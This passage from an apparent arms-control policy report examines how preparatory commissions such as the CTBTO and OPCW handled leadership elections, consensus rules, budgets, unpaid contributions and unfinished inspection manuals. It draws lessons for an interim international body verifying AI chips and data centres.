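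On 20 May, Floyd won the fifth round by 96 votes to 48, with two abstentions (The New Daily, *Australian, Dr Robert Floyd, elected to lead nuclear test-ban body*, 2021). This was exactly the two-thirds majority he needed (Kimball, *States Finally Settle on Next Leader for CTBTO*, 2021), so he would have fallen short again if one of his supporters had abstained.

The commission survived the election, and members later reappointed Floyd through 2029. An appointment is probably among the easier decisions to put to a vote. The ballot is secret, so the losing side cannot easily tell whom to punish, and the new head can start work without special cooperation from the states that voted no. A vote on inspection procedures would affect members for much longer, and if it were taken by a show of hands, everyone would know who had voted for them.

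A drafter could avoid much of this trouble by setting a term limit for the interim head, specifying who sets the ballot dates, and closing the list of voters some weeks before the first round. It would also help to name an acting head in advance. Zerbo's term was due to end on 31 July 2021, ten weeks after the deciding ballot, and a few more failed rounds would have left the secretariat without a leader. The same could easily happen to an AI body if its two most important members backed rival candidates.

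### A region without a candidate

A fallback vote helps only when there is a proposal or candidate to vote on. Under Rule 8, the test ban commission elects six Vice-Chairs, one on the recommendation of each geographical region. In its November 2025 statement, the European Union regretted that "once again" there was no nomination from the Middle East and South Asia group. The other members cannot fill that seat by a vote, because the rule does not let them nominate a candidate for it.

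The group probably failed to agree because Iran and Israel dispute whether Israel belongs in it, though the EU did not give a reason. In 2015 Israel's ambassador in Vienna said that Iran was "not willing to accept" that Israel belonged to its natural geographical group, according to Jewish Journal's *Israel links ratifying nuclear test ban to Iran ties* (2015). In a 1999 statement kept by the Federation of American Scientists, Israel had already named equal status in the commission's policy-making bodies, including those for the Middle East and South Asia, as one of three factors that would affect its ratification. It listed the same factor again in a statement published by CTBTO (2022).

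The rotation of the chair suggests that the problem is old. The six regions are supposed to chair the commission in turn for a year each, so each region's turn should come every six years. A Czech ambassador chaired it in 2021, and the candidate for 2026 was Latvian. Both countries belong to the Eastern European group, so the group's turn came after only five years, which suggests that another region had missed its turn.

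An empty Vice-Chair's seat does little direct damage, because a Vice-Chair mainly stands in for an absent chair and there are five others. But the quarrel over this minor office involves Israel, one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. Iran may be able to prolong the quarrel without a vote. It had lost its voting rights through arrears by December 2021, as Abdelkhayer and colleagues note, but the rules do not specify how a region picks its nominee or whether a state without a vote can take part in the choice.

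The crimes against humanity committee resolved a similar problem by letting all its members choose among the rival Eastern European candidates. An AI body could set a deadline for regional nominations and, if a region missed it, let the full membership elect someone from that region. It could also do without regional seats, which spread offices fairly around the world but bring regional disputes into a body that already has enough work.

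### Bodies with no vote to fall back on

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide only by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they tried to agree on how to regulate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human approval.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the proposal did not win consensus. Delegates argued over a few words until past four in the morning,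 then agreed on a weaker text. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Before the conference began, the same experts had reached consensus on what an instrument might contain, but not on its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference therefore returned the question of legal nature to them.

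Two thirds of the convention's 128 parties is 86, so the supporters of binding rules could have won a vote comfortably if they were all parties. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution of the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where a majority can decide. But a negotiation approved over the objections of the United States, Russia and Israel might well have gone ahead without them. The weaker text keeps these three major arms producers in the talks. Whether that is worth two more years depends on whether they will ever accept a binding rule, and nothing they did in Geneva suggests they are close to doing so.

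The rule on procedure is easier to criticise. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that procedural disagreements had also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention. In the test ban commission, a simple majority could have settled some of these points at once and the rest after a day. A key state gives up very little by accepting majority votes on agendas and meeting times, so a drafter should press for at least that.

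States frustrated with consensus can also move to another forum. Some observers and former military officials now want governments to be ready for a separate process outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). When negotiators in the Conference on Disarmament could not reach consensus on the text of the test ban treaty in 1996, its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. India, which had blocked the treaty in Geneva, has still not signed it.

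A veto does not guarantee that a reluctant state will attend either, though it may be necessary. The United Nations conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction agreed to decide only by consensus until it had settled its rules of procedure, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Israel could therefore have attended and blocked any decision it disliked, but it has stayed away. IAI, an Italian research institute, lists Israel's absence as one of the conference's two persistent problems.

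### The argument over consensus

*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) compares decision rules by two kinds of cost. The first is the cost to members of decisions imposed against their will, which falls as the required majority rises and disappears under unanimity. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, which grows with the required majority and grows fastest near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can demand concessions. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, so a group should require larger majorities for decisions that could seriously harm a member.

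By that standard, there is no reason to require the same majority for every decision. A bad choice of meeting dates does a member almost no harm, but an inspection method that exposed its chip designs or the workings of its most advanced models could harm it greatly, and it would reasonably want more protection in decisions about such methods.

The best argument for consensus in treaty-making is that a majority can adopt a text but cannot make powerful opponents apply it. *Negotiating by Consensus* (Buzan, 1981), a study of the Law of the Sea conference, argues that states turned to consensus because a voting majority often did not include the powerful countries whose cooperation a treaty needed. When the conference voted on the convention in 1982, the United States voted against it and then stayed out of the seabed commission.

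Supporters of voting reply that consensus is meant to produce agreements that the important states will carry out, but often fails to do so. More than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, for example, have produced no binding rule. Supporters can add that delay favours the states that want no rule. This objection is especially strong for AI, because a method of checking computing facilities could be out of date by the time every member had accepted it.

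Consensus is also unlikely to make states equal. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, examined trade negotiations in which every government could formally object. The United States and the European Community still dominated the results, because they could threaten to offer access to their markets under a different agreement. At the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization, they joined the new agreement and left the old one. Other governments then had to accept the whole package or lose the trading rights that the old agreement had guaranteed.

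For small states, this weakens the case for consensus, but voting would not necessarily serve them better. A majority of small states could have outvoted Washington and Brussels in those talks, and the two could still have left. Much depends on what a decision requires from the losing side. If the secretariat can carry it out alone, as it can when hiring staff or renting a laboratory in a willing country, the losers can do little to stop it and a vote saves time. If the decision requires their data, money or territory, the majority will eventually have to persuade them, which is usually easier before outvoting them.

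## How budgets are agreed, and what happens when states do not pay

A state can weaken a commission on its own by paying late. The test ban commission has depended on its members' payments for thirty years, and its accounts show roughly how much late payment costs.

### Shares, currencies and deadlines

The commission bases its members' shares on the United Nations scale, which depends mainly on national income. It adjusts the scale because some United Nations members, including India and Pakistan, have not signed the treaty and so pay nothing. The United States pays the most. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that criticises the arrangement, puts the US share at roughly 22 per cent, the same as the country's share of the United Nations budget.

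The commission sets its budget in dollars and euros to protect itself from exchange-rate swings. According to CTBTO, the 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. The published total of $139.3 million is based on an exchange rate of one dollar per euro. The euro has lately been worth more, so members actually owe somewhat more than this total.

The secretariat drafts a two-year programme and budget. An Advisory Group of financial experts comments on the draft. Working Group A, which handles administration and finance, then recommends a version to the plenary for adoption. In 2025 these bodies met in September, October and November. A government that finds the budget too high can object in Working Group A and again in the plenary.

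Under the founding resolution, a member that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the request for payment loses its vote until it does. The commission can excuse arrears that were beyond the member's control, as it did for nine states in 2020. The United Nations Charter is more lenient, removing a member's vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that tracks nuclear disarmament, says the commission also uses this two-year threshold, apparently confusing the two rules.

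The 365-day limit discourages long-standing debt but does little to prevent late payment. A member could pay eleven months late every year and keep its vote, while the commission did most of each year's work without that money. China paid nearly that late in 2025. It had paid nothing towards that year's share by 14 December, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025), but paid in full by the end of the month.

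The United States, the largest contributor, has lost its vote at least once. In May 2007, when the annual budget was about $100 million, it owed $38 million in contributions going back to 2002, according to The Washington Times (2007). Officials in Vienna warned that they could not finish the monitoring network without the money and that other countries might follow its example. The United States was fully paid up at the end of 2021 and, according to Hiroshima for Peace, again at the end of 2023.

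The CTBTO's annual report does not give the number of members currently without a vote. The number was 43 during the leadership contest of December 2020. Those without a vote at the end of 2021 included Brazil, Chile, Iran and Nigeria, so the rule affects sizeable economies as well as very poor states.

### The budget for 2026 and 2027

The argument over the latest budget was about inflation. Zero nominal growth keeps a budget at the same sum of money, so it buys less each year as prices rise, while zero real growth raises the budget in line with prices. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the commission would need an extra 4.2 million dollars in 2026 and 8.5 million in 2027 to buy what it bought in 2025.

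The secretariat produced several budget drafts. In October 2025, the G77 (2025), a coalition of developing countries that speaks together with China in Vienna, responded to one of them by asking for savings and for zero real growth "where feasible". Working Group A then recommended zero nominal growth, and the secretariat revised the draft to match.

When the plenary opened on 10 November, several governments accepted the figure with regret. The European Union agreed with the Executive Secretary that the freeze would affect the upkeep of the monitoring stations. Australia, which hosts 21 of the network's facilities, regretted in its *Australian National Statement to the 65th Preparatory Commission Meeting* (Australian Embassy, Vienna, 2025) that the cuts would postpone any decision on long-term funding for the stations. It also acknowledged that the secretariat had moved a significant part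 of the smaller budget towards upkeep.

Japan was more positive. Its *Statement by Ambassador Mr. Atsushi KAIFU at the 65th Session* (Kaifu, 2025) praised the secretariat's prudence and said the commission's work could not last without consensus on the budget.

The American position is harder to establish. TASS's *US fails to clarify its position on nuclear tests* reports a complaint by Russia's envoy that the American delegation had discussed technical and financial issues instead of explaining its plans for nuclear testing, but he did not say what it wanted on the budget. The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), delivered at that year's conference of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, supported zero nominal growth. The American delegation probably took the same position in Vienna.

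The commission adopted the budget by consensus at the November session. *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership* (2025), a Philippine government account, credits the country's ambassador, who chaired Working Group A, with finding agreement despite "widely disparate views on the budget level". The government is praising its own diplomat, but the other statements also show that there was disagreement. The total for 2026 was 139,308,800 dollars, the same as for 2025.

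### Wear on the monitoring stations

Since most of the network now exists, the commission's main technical expense is keeping it running. It has already kept major equipment in use longer than planned, and CTBTO says it cannot go on operating equipment past the end of its useful life. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. In 2023 the secretariat proposed a two-stage plan for upkeep, and members were still considering its options for the second stage when they froze the budget.

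The commission had a cash surplus of 26.1 million dollars from 2022 and 2023, and members eased the budget freeze by giving up their claim to 12.4 million of it. About 9.9 million went to the stations and 2.3 million to training and other help for members with less technical capacity. The 12.4 million is close to what two years of 3 per cent inflation would cost (12.7 million), but it is available only once.

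The freeze has not visibly harmed the data so far. In August 2026 the EU (2026) acknowledged that data availability had stayed high in the first half of the year, though it remained worried about the budget. In May the EU (2026) had warned of growing "technical debt", meaning postponed maintenance that the commission will have to pay for later, perhaps at a higher price. Old equipment may run for years before it fails, so six months of high data availability is weak evidence about the freeze's eventual effect.

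A budget freeze would probably affect an AI verification body sooner. A seismometer can stay useful for decades because the physics of an explosion does not change, but tools for checking AI chips would need frequent updates as manufacturers changed their designs. With a fixed budget, the body might have to choose between updating its old tools and developing new ones.

### The update for 2027

States kept arguing after they adopted a two-year budget, because the secretariat proposes an update for the second year. Working Group A received the first proposals for 2027 in May 2026. The EU supported them, while the G77 (2026) wanted more savings and the smallest possible adjustment for prices.

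Working Group A asked for a new version. In June the EU (2026) said it was ready to discuss the matter soon and asked the secretariat how it would cope with the current financial situation. The secretariat presented its revision in July, and the EU supported that too. In August the G77 (2026) took note of the freeze and repeated its preference for zero real growth where feasible.

According to CTBTO's *Schedule of Sessions*, the plenary was due to meet again from 25 to 27 November 2026. Its decision on the 2027 update was not public at the time of writing. Even if it adopted the update at that session, the secretariat would have had about five weeks to prepare for the new budget year.

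### What members paid

An approved budget only sets how much the secretariat may spend. By the end of 2025, the secretariat had collected 84.3 per cent of that year's dollar contributions and 83.5 per cent of its euro contributions, down from 95.4 and 93.4 per cent a year earlier. If the contributions due equalled the budget, the 2025 shortfall was about 22 million dollars, with euros converted at the budget's exchange rate.

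The payment lists show which members had paid, but not how much they owed. The latest list used here, CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), dates from August. Each row of the table covers contributions for that calendar year.

| Date | United States | China | Russia | Members paid in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2025 | In part | Nothing | In full | 102 |
| 31 December 2025 | In part | In full | In full | 104 |
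| 23 August 2026 | Nothing | In part | In part | 95 |

At the end of 2025, 20 members had paid only part of their contributions for that year and 63 had paid nothing, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025). Most of the 63 are small contributors, so they probably account for little of the unpaid total.

The United States was probably the largest debtor. The fall in collection rates since 2024 amounts to about 15 million dollars, roughly half of the American share, which would be consistent with the United States having paid half of it. This is only an estimate, because the CTBTO's annual report does not name debtors. If the United States has still not paid the rest of its 2025 share, it should by now have lost its vote under the 365-day rule.

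China's delay was shorter but also involved a large sum. China pays about 20 per cent under the United Nations scale of assessments. If its share of the commission's budget is similar, the commission had collected less than two thirds of the year's contributions by mid-December.

The commission nevertheless spent 158 million dollars in 2025, more than the year's budget. It took about 35 million of that from its Capital Investment Fund and its multiyear funds, which are separate from the General Fund that pays most of its running costs. These funds can keep projects going through a bad year, but the commission has to refill them eventually.

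### If the largest contributor pays late

If the United States owed 22 per cent of the 2026 budget and paid nothing until 31 December, while every other member paid in full on 1 January, the commission would run out of money around 12 October unless it had reserves. The American share would be 30.6 million dollars at the budget exchange rate, with 17.7 million due in dollars and the equivalent of 12.9 million dollars due in euros. The commission spends an average of 11.6 million dollars a month.

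Some other members also fail to pay on time. If they left another 5 per cent of the total unpaid, about the same share as all members together left unpaid in 2024, the money would run out in late September.

The secretariat would spend the autumn borrowing from its reserves or postponing work until the American payment arrived in December, although the accounts for the year would look almost normal. It could not easily lay off staff on fixed-term contracts for eleven weeks, so it would probably cut or delay repairs, purchases and travel first. Voluntary contributions are far too small to cover the shortfall. The EU has given more than 36 million euros since 2006, an average of less than two million a year.

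An AI body that copied the United Nations scale would depend on its two essential members for about 42 per cent of its money. If both paid at the end of the year, the body would run out of money around the end of July. Drafters could lower this risk by capping any one state's share, though other members would then have to pay more or accept a smaller programme. The body could also collect contributions a year ahead, or build a reserve as large as its biggest contributor's annual share before signing long contracts.

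### A budget crisis at the OPCW

A shortfall can become serious even in an organisation whose treaty is in force, such as the OPCW. Its members try for consensus but can adopt a budget by a two-thirds vote. According to TASS (2026), Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told them on 23 November 2026 that about 20 million euros, or a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived. She had asked every division of the secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027.

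The United States was responsible for most of the gap. By October it had paid only 20 per cent of its 17 million euro contribution, according to a biological and chemical weapons expert who spoke to Reuters for *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Straits Times, 2026). If that was still true in November, the United States owed 13.6 million euros, about two thirds of the gap. Dallafior blamed the organisation's largest payer without naming it, and two other sources confirmed that the United States had not paid in full.

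The pause threatens work that only the OPCW is well placed to do. Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, its inspectors and the Syrian authorities have found large quantities of lethal chemical weapons that his government never declared. They are now preparing to destroy the weapons, but Dallafior listed deployments to Syria among the activities that would stop in December.

The organisation had already used up its reserve of 8 million euros, which was enough to fund about five weeks of its annual budget of 83 million. A reserve equal to the full American contribution would have covered the American debt, with more than three million euros left over.

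The right to vote on a budget did not prevent any of this. Two thirds of the members can set how much each member owes, but the OPCW still has to wait for governments to transfer the money. The case does not show that consensus would have worked better, because the Trump administration has also left many of its commitments to United Nations bodies unpaid.

### Did consensus keep the budget low?

Deciding by consensus may have cost the test ban commission a few million dollars a year in funding. The EU and Australia regretted the budget freeze, and the G77 wanted zero real growth where feasible. Together these governments could have formed a two-thirds majority for a budget that kept up with inflation. But the G77 also asked for savings and the smallest possible price adjustment, so some of its members might have abstained or voted against an increase. The commission adopted the budget by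 consensus, so there was no vote to show whether that majority existed.

Supporters of a larger budget also had to consider how the outvoted states would react. Adjusting the 2026 budget for 3 per cent inflation would have added 4.2 million dollars, but the commission would have lost 30.6 million if the United States had responded by withholding a full year's contribution. On those figures alone, a vote would have been worth the risk only if it raised the chance of such a refusal by less than about 14 percentage points, and a delegation could reasonably have decided not to seek one.

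The case for making budget concessions to a large payer is weaker if it withholds its money anyway. By late August 2026 the United States had paid nothing towards a budget frozen at a level it probably favoured.

Some of the resistance may also concern what the assessment covers. The Hudson Institute argues that American taxpayers pay twice, because the Defense Department spends millions of dollars a year on the monitoring stations in the United States on top of the country's contribution to the commission. It proposes that the United States pay only its proportional share of the cost of those stations and that the commission pay the rest, which would leave the commission less for stations elsewhere. Countries in an AI agreement could make the same complaint if they had to pay for inspections of their own computing centres as well as contribute to the central budget. The agreement's founders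 could settle in advance whether such spending counts towards a member's assessment, and who would check the amounts.

The available evidence suggests that budgets agreed by consensus mostly reflected how much the main contributors would accept. The consensus rule may have cost the commission an adjustment for inflation, a small sum compared with the contributions that went unpaid. This judgment is tentative because the American position in Vienna is inferred and the commission negotiates its budgets in private. If it is right, drafters of the rules for an AI body should probably worry more about how long the secretariat could keep working if the United States or China did not pay than about whether members can vote on the budget.

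## How technical rules are agreed, and why many stay unfinished

A secretariat with enough money still cannot inspect anything until member states agree on which instruments inspectors may carry, how to protect a sample on its way to a laboratory, what a factory may hide from them, and other rules for inspections. When the chemical weapons commission closed in April 1997, it had finished only 10 of the 23 drafts on the main technical list in its founding text. The test ban commission's manual for on-site inspections, which was being drafted by 1998, is still a draft.

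### From expert group to plenary

The chemical weapons commission gave administration and finance to Working Group A and verification to Working Group B. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997), Working Group B set up 20 expert groups in four years, on subjects from analytical chemistry to abandoned weapons.

A typical rule began in one of these groups. For example, experts drafted requirements for a kit to take samples from munitions, and Working Group B asked the commission to adopt them. The commission adopted them at its tenth session, then recommended them to the first conference of the parties, which had the final say on rules for the new organisation.

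The test ban commission uses a similar route, but it starts with "task leaders", specialists who each prepare one subject. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) describes how ten task leaders drafted reports before the April 1997 meeting, with comments from experts in their home countries, and revised them in informal meetings during the session. The route was still producing decisions in 2025, when specialists in seismic and sound signals proposed that a newer program, NET-VISA, make the first list of possible events for human analysts to check, and Working Group B accepted.

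The chemical weapons commission took all its decisions by consensus, although its rules allowed a vote, and its groups normally passed a text upwards only when they had agreed on it. A delegation that disliked a text could therefore stop it in the expert group, the working group or the plenary, or at the conference if its government had ratified the treaty. If a text had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of these four stages, it would have about a 66 per cent chance of passing them all.

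A government faces the fewest consequences when it objects early. An official in a technical meeting can say that their government needs more time, and few people outside the room will hear about it. The text then stays at the technical stage, so the plenary never gets to vote on it.

A legal question about alleged chemical attacks got stuck in this way. A state that suspected an attack could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a place that another state controls. The convention had a separate procedure for investigating alleged use, and the secretariat wrote a legal opinion on how the two fitted together. OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* records that an expert group could not accept the opinion in early 1995 and returned to the subject in May, but it does not name the delegations that objected. Guidelines for investigating alleged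 use were still listed as unresolved when the commission closed.

These stages also let specialists judge technical questions that ambassadors in a plenary cannot, such as whether a sampling kit will work, and correct a bad draft before governments become attached to it.

When members could not agree to adopt something, they sometimes accepted a weaker decision. Working Group B "noted" many technical specifications instead of adopting them. The commission added one instrument to its equipment list only for budgeting, training and evaluation, so the secretariat could prepare to use it before members had approved it for real inspections.

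Members set a deadline for objections to the headquarters agreement with the Netherlands. They approved the text provisionally in December 1996, and the approval became final on 10 January 1997 because no delegation had objected by then. Under this procedure, silence counts as acceptance. Any government can still veto a text by objecting before the deadline, but governments with no strong view cannot delay it by failing to respond.

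### What the chemical weapons commission left open

Paragraph 12 of the Paris Resolution, the commission's founding text, required the commission to prepare 23 draft agreements, provisions and guidelines for the first conference of the parties. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, found that it had settled 10 of them and left 13 open by the time the conference met in May 1997. The commission had also identified another 46 unresolved issues, and the conference settled only two of those. The 46 issues ranged from the exact meaning of "chemical weapon" to the treatment of plants that process castor beans, the source of the poison ricin.

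Kenyon had headed the commission's provisional secretariat, and Feakes had worked for the permanent one. They knew the subject well but had some reason to think well of how the staff had coped.

One of the 13 open drafts was the list of equipment that inspectors could bring. Without an approved list, an inspected state could reject any instrument. *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kelle, 1997) reports that China and India wanted a different list for each type of inspection. They gave this up at the conference, but India still insisted that all the equipment be commercially available to the parties. On the last day, India accepted a compromise that gave every member the right to familiarise itself with the equipment before inspectors brought it into the country. A state that believed it had been denied this right could refuse to let inspectors use the equipment.

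Members also disagreed about who should pay for verifying the destruction of chemical weapons. The United States, which had a large stockpile to destroy, wanted the organisation to cover most of the verification costs at first and be repaid after the inspections. Most other members resisted because this would have raised everyone's contributions. As a compromise, the United States agreed to pay from the start for everything "directly and unquestionably related" to verifying the destruction of its weapons.

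Feakes and Kenyon followed the issues until 2000. The table combines their figures for the later conferences.

| Where the issue came from | Items | Settled at the first conference | Settled at later conferences | Settled in practice | No formal decision by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Resolution | 36 | 19 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Added by the commission | 46 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 24 |

The first row has 36 items, although paragraph 12 listed only 23 drafts, probably mainly because the commission divided some drafts into smaller issues, as Feakes and Kenyon mention. The draft on inspection procedures, for example, left separate questions about production facilities, old weapons, abandoned weapons, challenge inspections and alleged use. The count may also include some of the resolution's organisational tasks. Feakes and Kenyon warn against reading too much precision into the individual numbers.

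The organisation started work despite the unfinished rules. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, parties began to declare their weapons and facilities in May, and the first inspections took place in June. The commission had already hired much of the staff, and 148 trainee inspectors had started their courses in January.

After the first conference, 61 of the 82 items in the table were still open. Over the next three years, the parties settled 12 of them by formal decision. The secretariat or the Executive Council, the organisation's smaller governing body, settled another 22 in practice. Often the secretariat applied its own approach and no state objected. According to Feakes and Kenyon, some questions that the commission had discussed for years without consensus became quite easy to settle once inspections began. Others turned out not to need an answer, and the parties dropped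 them from the list.

Kelle, an outside researcher writing in May 1997, also expected the secretariat to improvise where the convention's deadlines left it no choice, but he thought governments would then argue fiercely over its solutions. Feakes and Kenyon describe something closer to tacit acceptance, which suggests that many delegations cared less about the exact answer than their earlier objections implied. But states may also have stayed silent because a practice had not yet affected them. Inspectors have little protection if a powerful state later objects to a solution that was only tacitly accepted.

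Practice can also settle only the rules that people use. Visits to declared sites taught inspectors a great deal about those sites, but much less about challenge inspections, which require one government to accuse another. Some questions arose only after work had begun. The United States did not declare its chemical industry for the first three years, so other governments looked more closely at how the secretariat chose industrial sites in their own countries. Feakes and Kenyon thought several new disputes would not have arisen without that delay.

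### The test ban's inspection manual

The test ban commission could not settle its inspection rules through practice in the same way, because nobody can request an inspection until the treaty is in force. In April 1997, Working Group B had only a tentative list of subjects for guidelines. The UN's *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998), issued in August 1998, was a 68-page first draft of one chapter. It was a "rolling text", which negotiators keep amending from one meeting to the next.

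At the end of 2025 the signatories were still negotiating the manual. According to CTBTO, the secretariat kept one version unchanged for the field exercise in Namibia so that it could train inspectors from a stable text. In November 2025 ten experts from eight signatories made the first systematic attempt to compare the secretariat's working instructions with the draft manual.

The commission's account of that year does not list the disputed clauses or the governments behind them, but an earlier meeting gives some idea of where interests may conflict. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011) describes a meeting of technical experts in Austria in May 2011. One presentation covered how to check the inspectors' equipment and software, and "blinding", which means restricting what an instrument can measure or show. A state with secret military sites will want strong restrictions,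 while inspectors will want enough data to tell whether a nuclear explosion took place. Better instruments can narrow this disagreement, but governments still have to decide how much information an inspected state must give up.

The workshop also found technical problems. Experts began defining the inspection equipment in 2000 and had to rework the list in 2011, partly because the technology had changed. Their specifications for cameras, position finding and aftershock detection were fairly complete, but those for surveying radiation, taking radioactive samples and imaging the ground at several wavelengths still needed considerable development. The experts also lacked an agreed plan for how inspectors would use the equipment, which made it harder to specify what it had to do.

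A slow negotiation can create extra work, as it did with cameras. Early discussions, from 1998, concerned analogue and instant cameras. By 2011 digital cameras had replaced both, and the experts agreed that a digital camera's screen could do the job of an instant photograph. A drafter of rules for checking AI chips would therefore do better to specify what an instrument must be able to detect than to name a device.

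### What field exercises can settle

The commission tests its inspection methods in field exercises. It held a large one in 2008 and then prepared for the next through several smaller ones. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) describes the first two of these smaller exercises, held in April and September 2012. In April the secretariat practised launching an inspection, from choosing the team to packing its equipment. In September more than 90 people, with 65 tonnes of equipment, practised arriving in a country, negotiating with its representatives, setting up a base and writing up their preliminary findings.

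These exercises showed clear progress in logistics and planning since 2008. They also exposed weaknesses in health and safety and in equipment checks at the base. The organisers meant to use some of the feedback in the draft manual. But the September exercise did not include measurements or sampling, so it could not test whether a team could base its findings on real evidence.

The full exercise, held in Jordan at the end of 2014, let the commission test the whole inspection team in the field, but it did not lead members to finish the manual. Sri Lanka was due to host the next exercise but withdrew in February 2025. The commission then turned to Namibia, which had offered to host an exercise in 2022, and postponed the event to 2026. Any changes to the manual based on lessons from Namibia will also need the members' agreement.

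A field exercise can show how long an inspection takes or whether two instruments interfere with each other. It is less useful for deciding what an unwilling government must reveal, because the host has volunteered and nobody has accused it of breaking the treaty. An AI body's trials would have the same limitation if they used only data centres whose owners had offered them. The body could learn more if the host tried to hide an activity that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

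### Why the monitoring network got further

The test ban commission has been much more successful with its monitoring stations, although it works under the same decision rule. By the end of 2025 it had certified that 91 per cent of them met the technical requirements for their part of the network.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
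| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

The commission had installed eight more stations but not yet certified them, and had not started work on 13 others. Equipment for detecting radioactive noble gases, which can escape from an underground explosion, was further behind, with 32 of the 40 planned systems installed and 26 certified.

The monitoring network had several advantages over the inspection manual. The treaty listed the stations, so the commission did not have to negotiate their locations. In April 1997 Working Group B proposed adopting technical specifications immediately, surveying 55 sites that year and buying 19 stations. It did not wait for complete operating manuals, although the network also needs manuals that only the first conference of the parties can approve.

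The commission can also build one station at a time. A host that withholds permission delays only the stations on its own territory, as China did for years. The inspection manual, however, is a single text, so one government's objection can hold up a rule for everyone. The stations also give signatories useful data now, while the manual will have no real use until the treaty is in force.

An interim AI body could divide its work similarly. Members might agree on a common format for reporting computing capacity and start using it while still negotiating access to data centres. But they might also complete the easy parts and keep postponing the checks that matter most, and the test ban commission's uneven progress gives some reason to worry about that.

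### Consensus, technical difficulty and missing deadlines

The consensus rule explains some of the delay. India was able to hold up a common equipment list almost alone because the other governments wanted its agreement. But if consensus were the main cause, the monitoring network should have been delayed about as much as the manual.

The right to vote does not guarantee speed, as one chemical weapons issue also shows. The commission had failed to agree on how much of a listed chemical a mixture could contain before a state had to declare it. The conference of the parties could have voted on the question once the convention entered into force in 1997, but it took more than twelve years to adopt OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009), which covered only some of the chemicals concerned. The members then had to put the limits into national law, and OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey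 on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) shows that the secretariat was still checking their progress in July 2025.

Technical difficulty better explains why some inspection equipment is unfinished. At the end of 2025 the commission was still designing a prototype to measure argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion can produce in the surrounding rock. Noble gas systems also lag behind the rest of the network. But disputes about who pays for an inspection, or whether a state can buy the inspectors' instruments, were not mainly technical. The United States' absence from the inspection programme for several years after 2001 probably slowed the work too.

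The manual's delay is probably due more to the lack of a deadline than to either consensus or technical difficulty. The International Criminal Court's preparatory commission met its two deadlines but did not define aggression, which had no deadline, though aggression was also an unusually contentious subject.

The chemical weapons commission is a closer test. The convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995. The 180-day countdown could therefore have begun at any time from July 1994, but it began at the end of October 1996. For more than two years, members could not tell whether they had six months left or much longer. The conference that followed had a fixed end date and urgent work, and India accepted the equipment compromise on the last day.

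The conference also had fewer voters than the commission. OPCW's *Report of the First Session of the Conference* (1997) lists 80 participating states parties, while the commission had 162 members. Having fewer governments may have helped with other issues, but it does not easily explain the equipment compromise, because India, which had been blocking the list, was still there. The approaching deadline and the need to start inspections are more likely reasons, though they came at the same time and their effects are hard to separate.

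Governments left some work unfinished despite the deadline. Kelle observed that delegations took up only the issues they had to settle for the organisation to function. A deadline seems to work best when missing it would stop something governments want to happen.

The test ban's inspection manual has no such deadline. Members need to finish it for the first conference of the parties, but that conference has no date. Until it meets, a government can object to a clause without delaying any inspections. The field exercises are the closest thing to a deadline, because the secretariat has to choose a text to train from by a certain date, even while governments are still negotiating the final one.

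## How the United States and China have acted in preparatory commissions

The test ban treaty cannot enter into force without the United States and China, and an interim AI body would depend on the same two governments. The United States stayed out of the seabed commission, helped to draft texts for the International Criminal Court before rejecting it, and has sat in the test ban commission for thirty years without ratifying the treaty. The best evidence about China comes from the test ban commission. China signed the treaty early but was slow to bring its monitoring stations into the network.

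### An empty seat in the seabed commission

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created an International Seabed Authority to control mining in international waters. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private firms could mine too, but would have to accept production limits and transfer technology to the Enterprise and developing countries.

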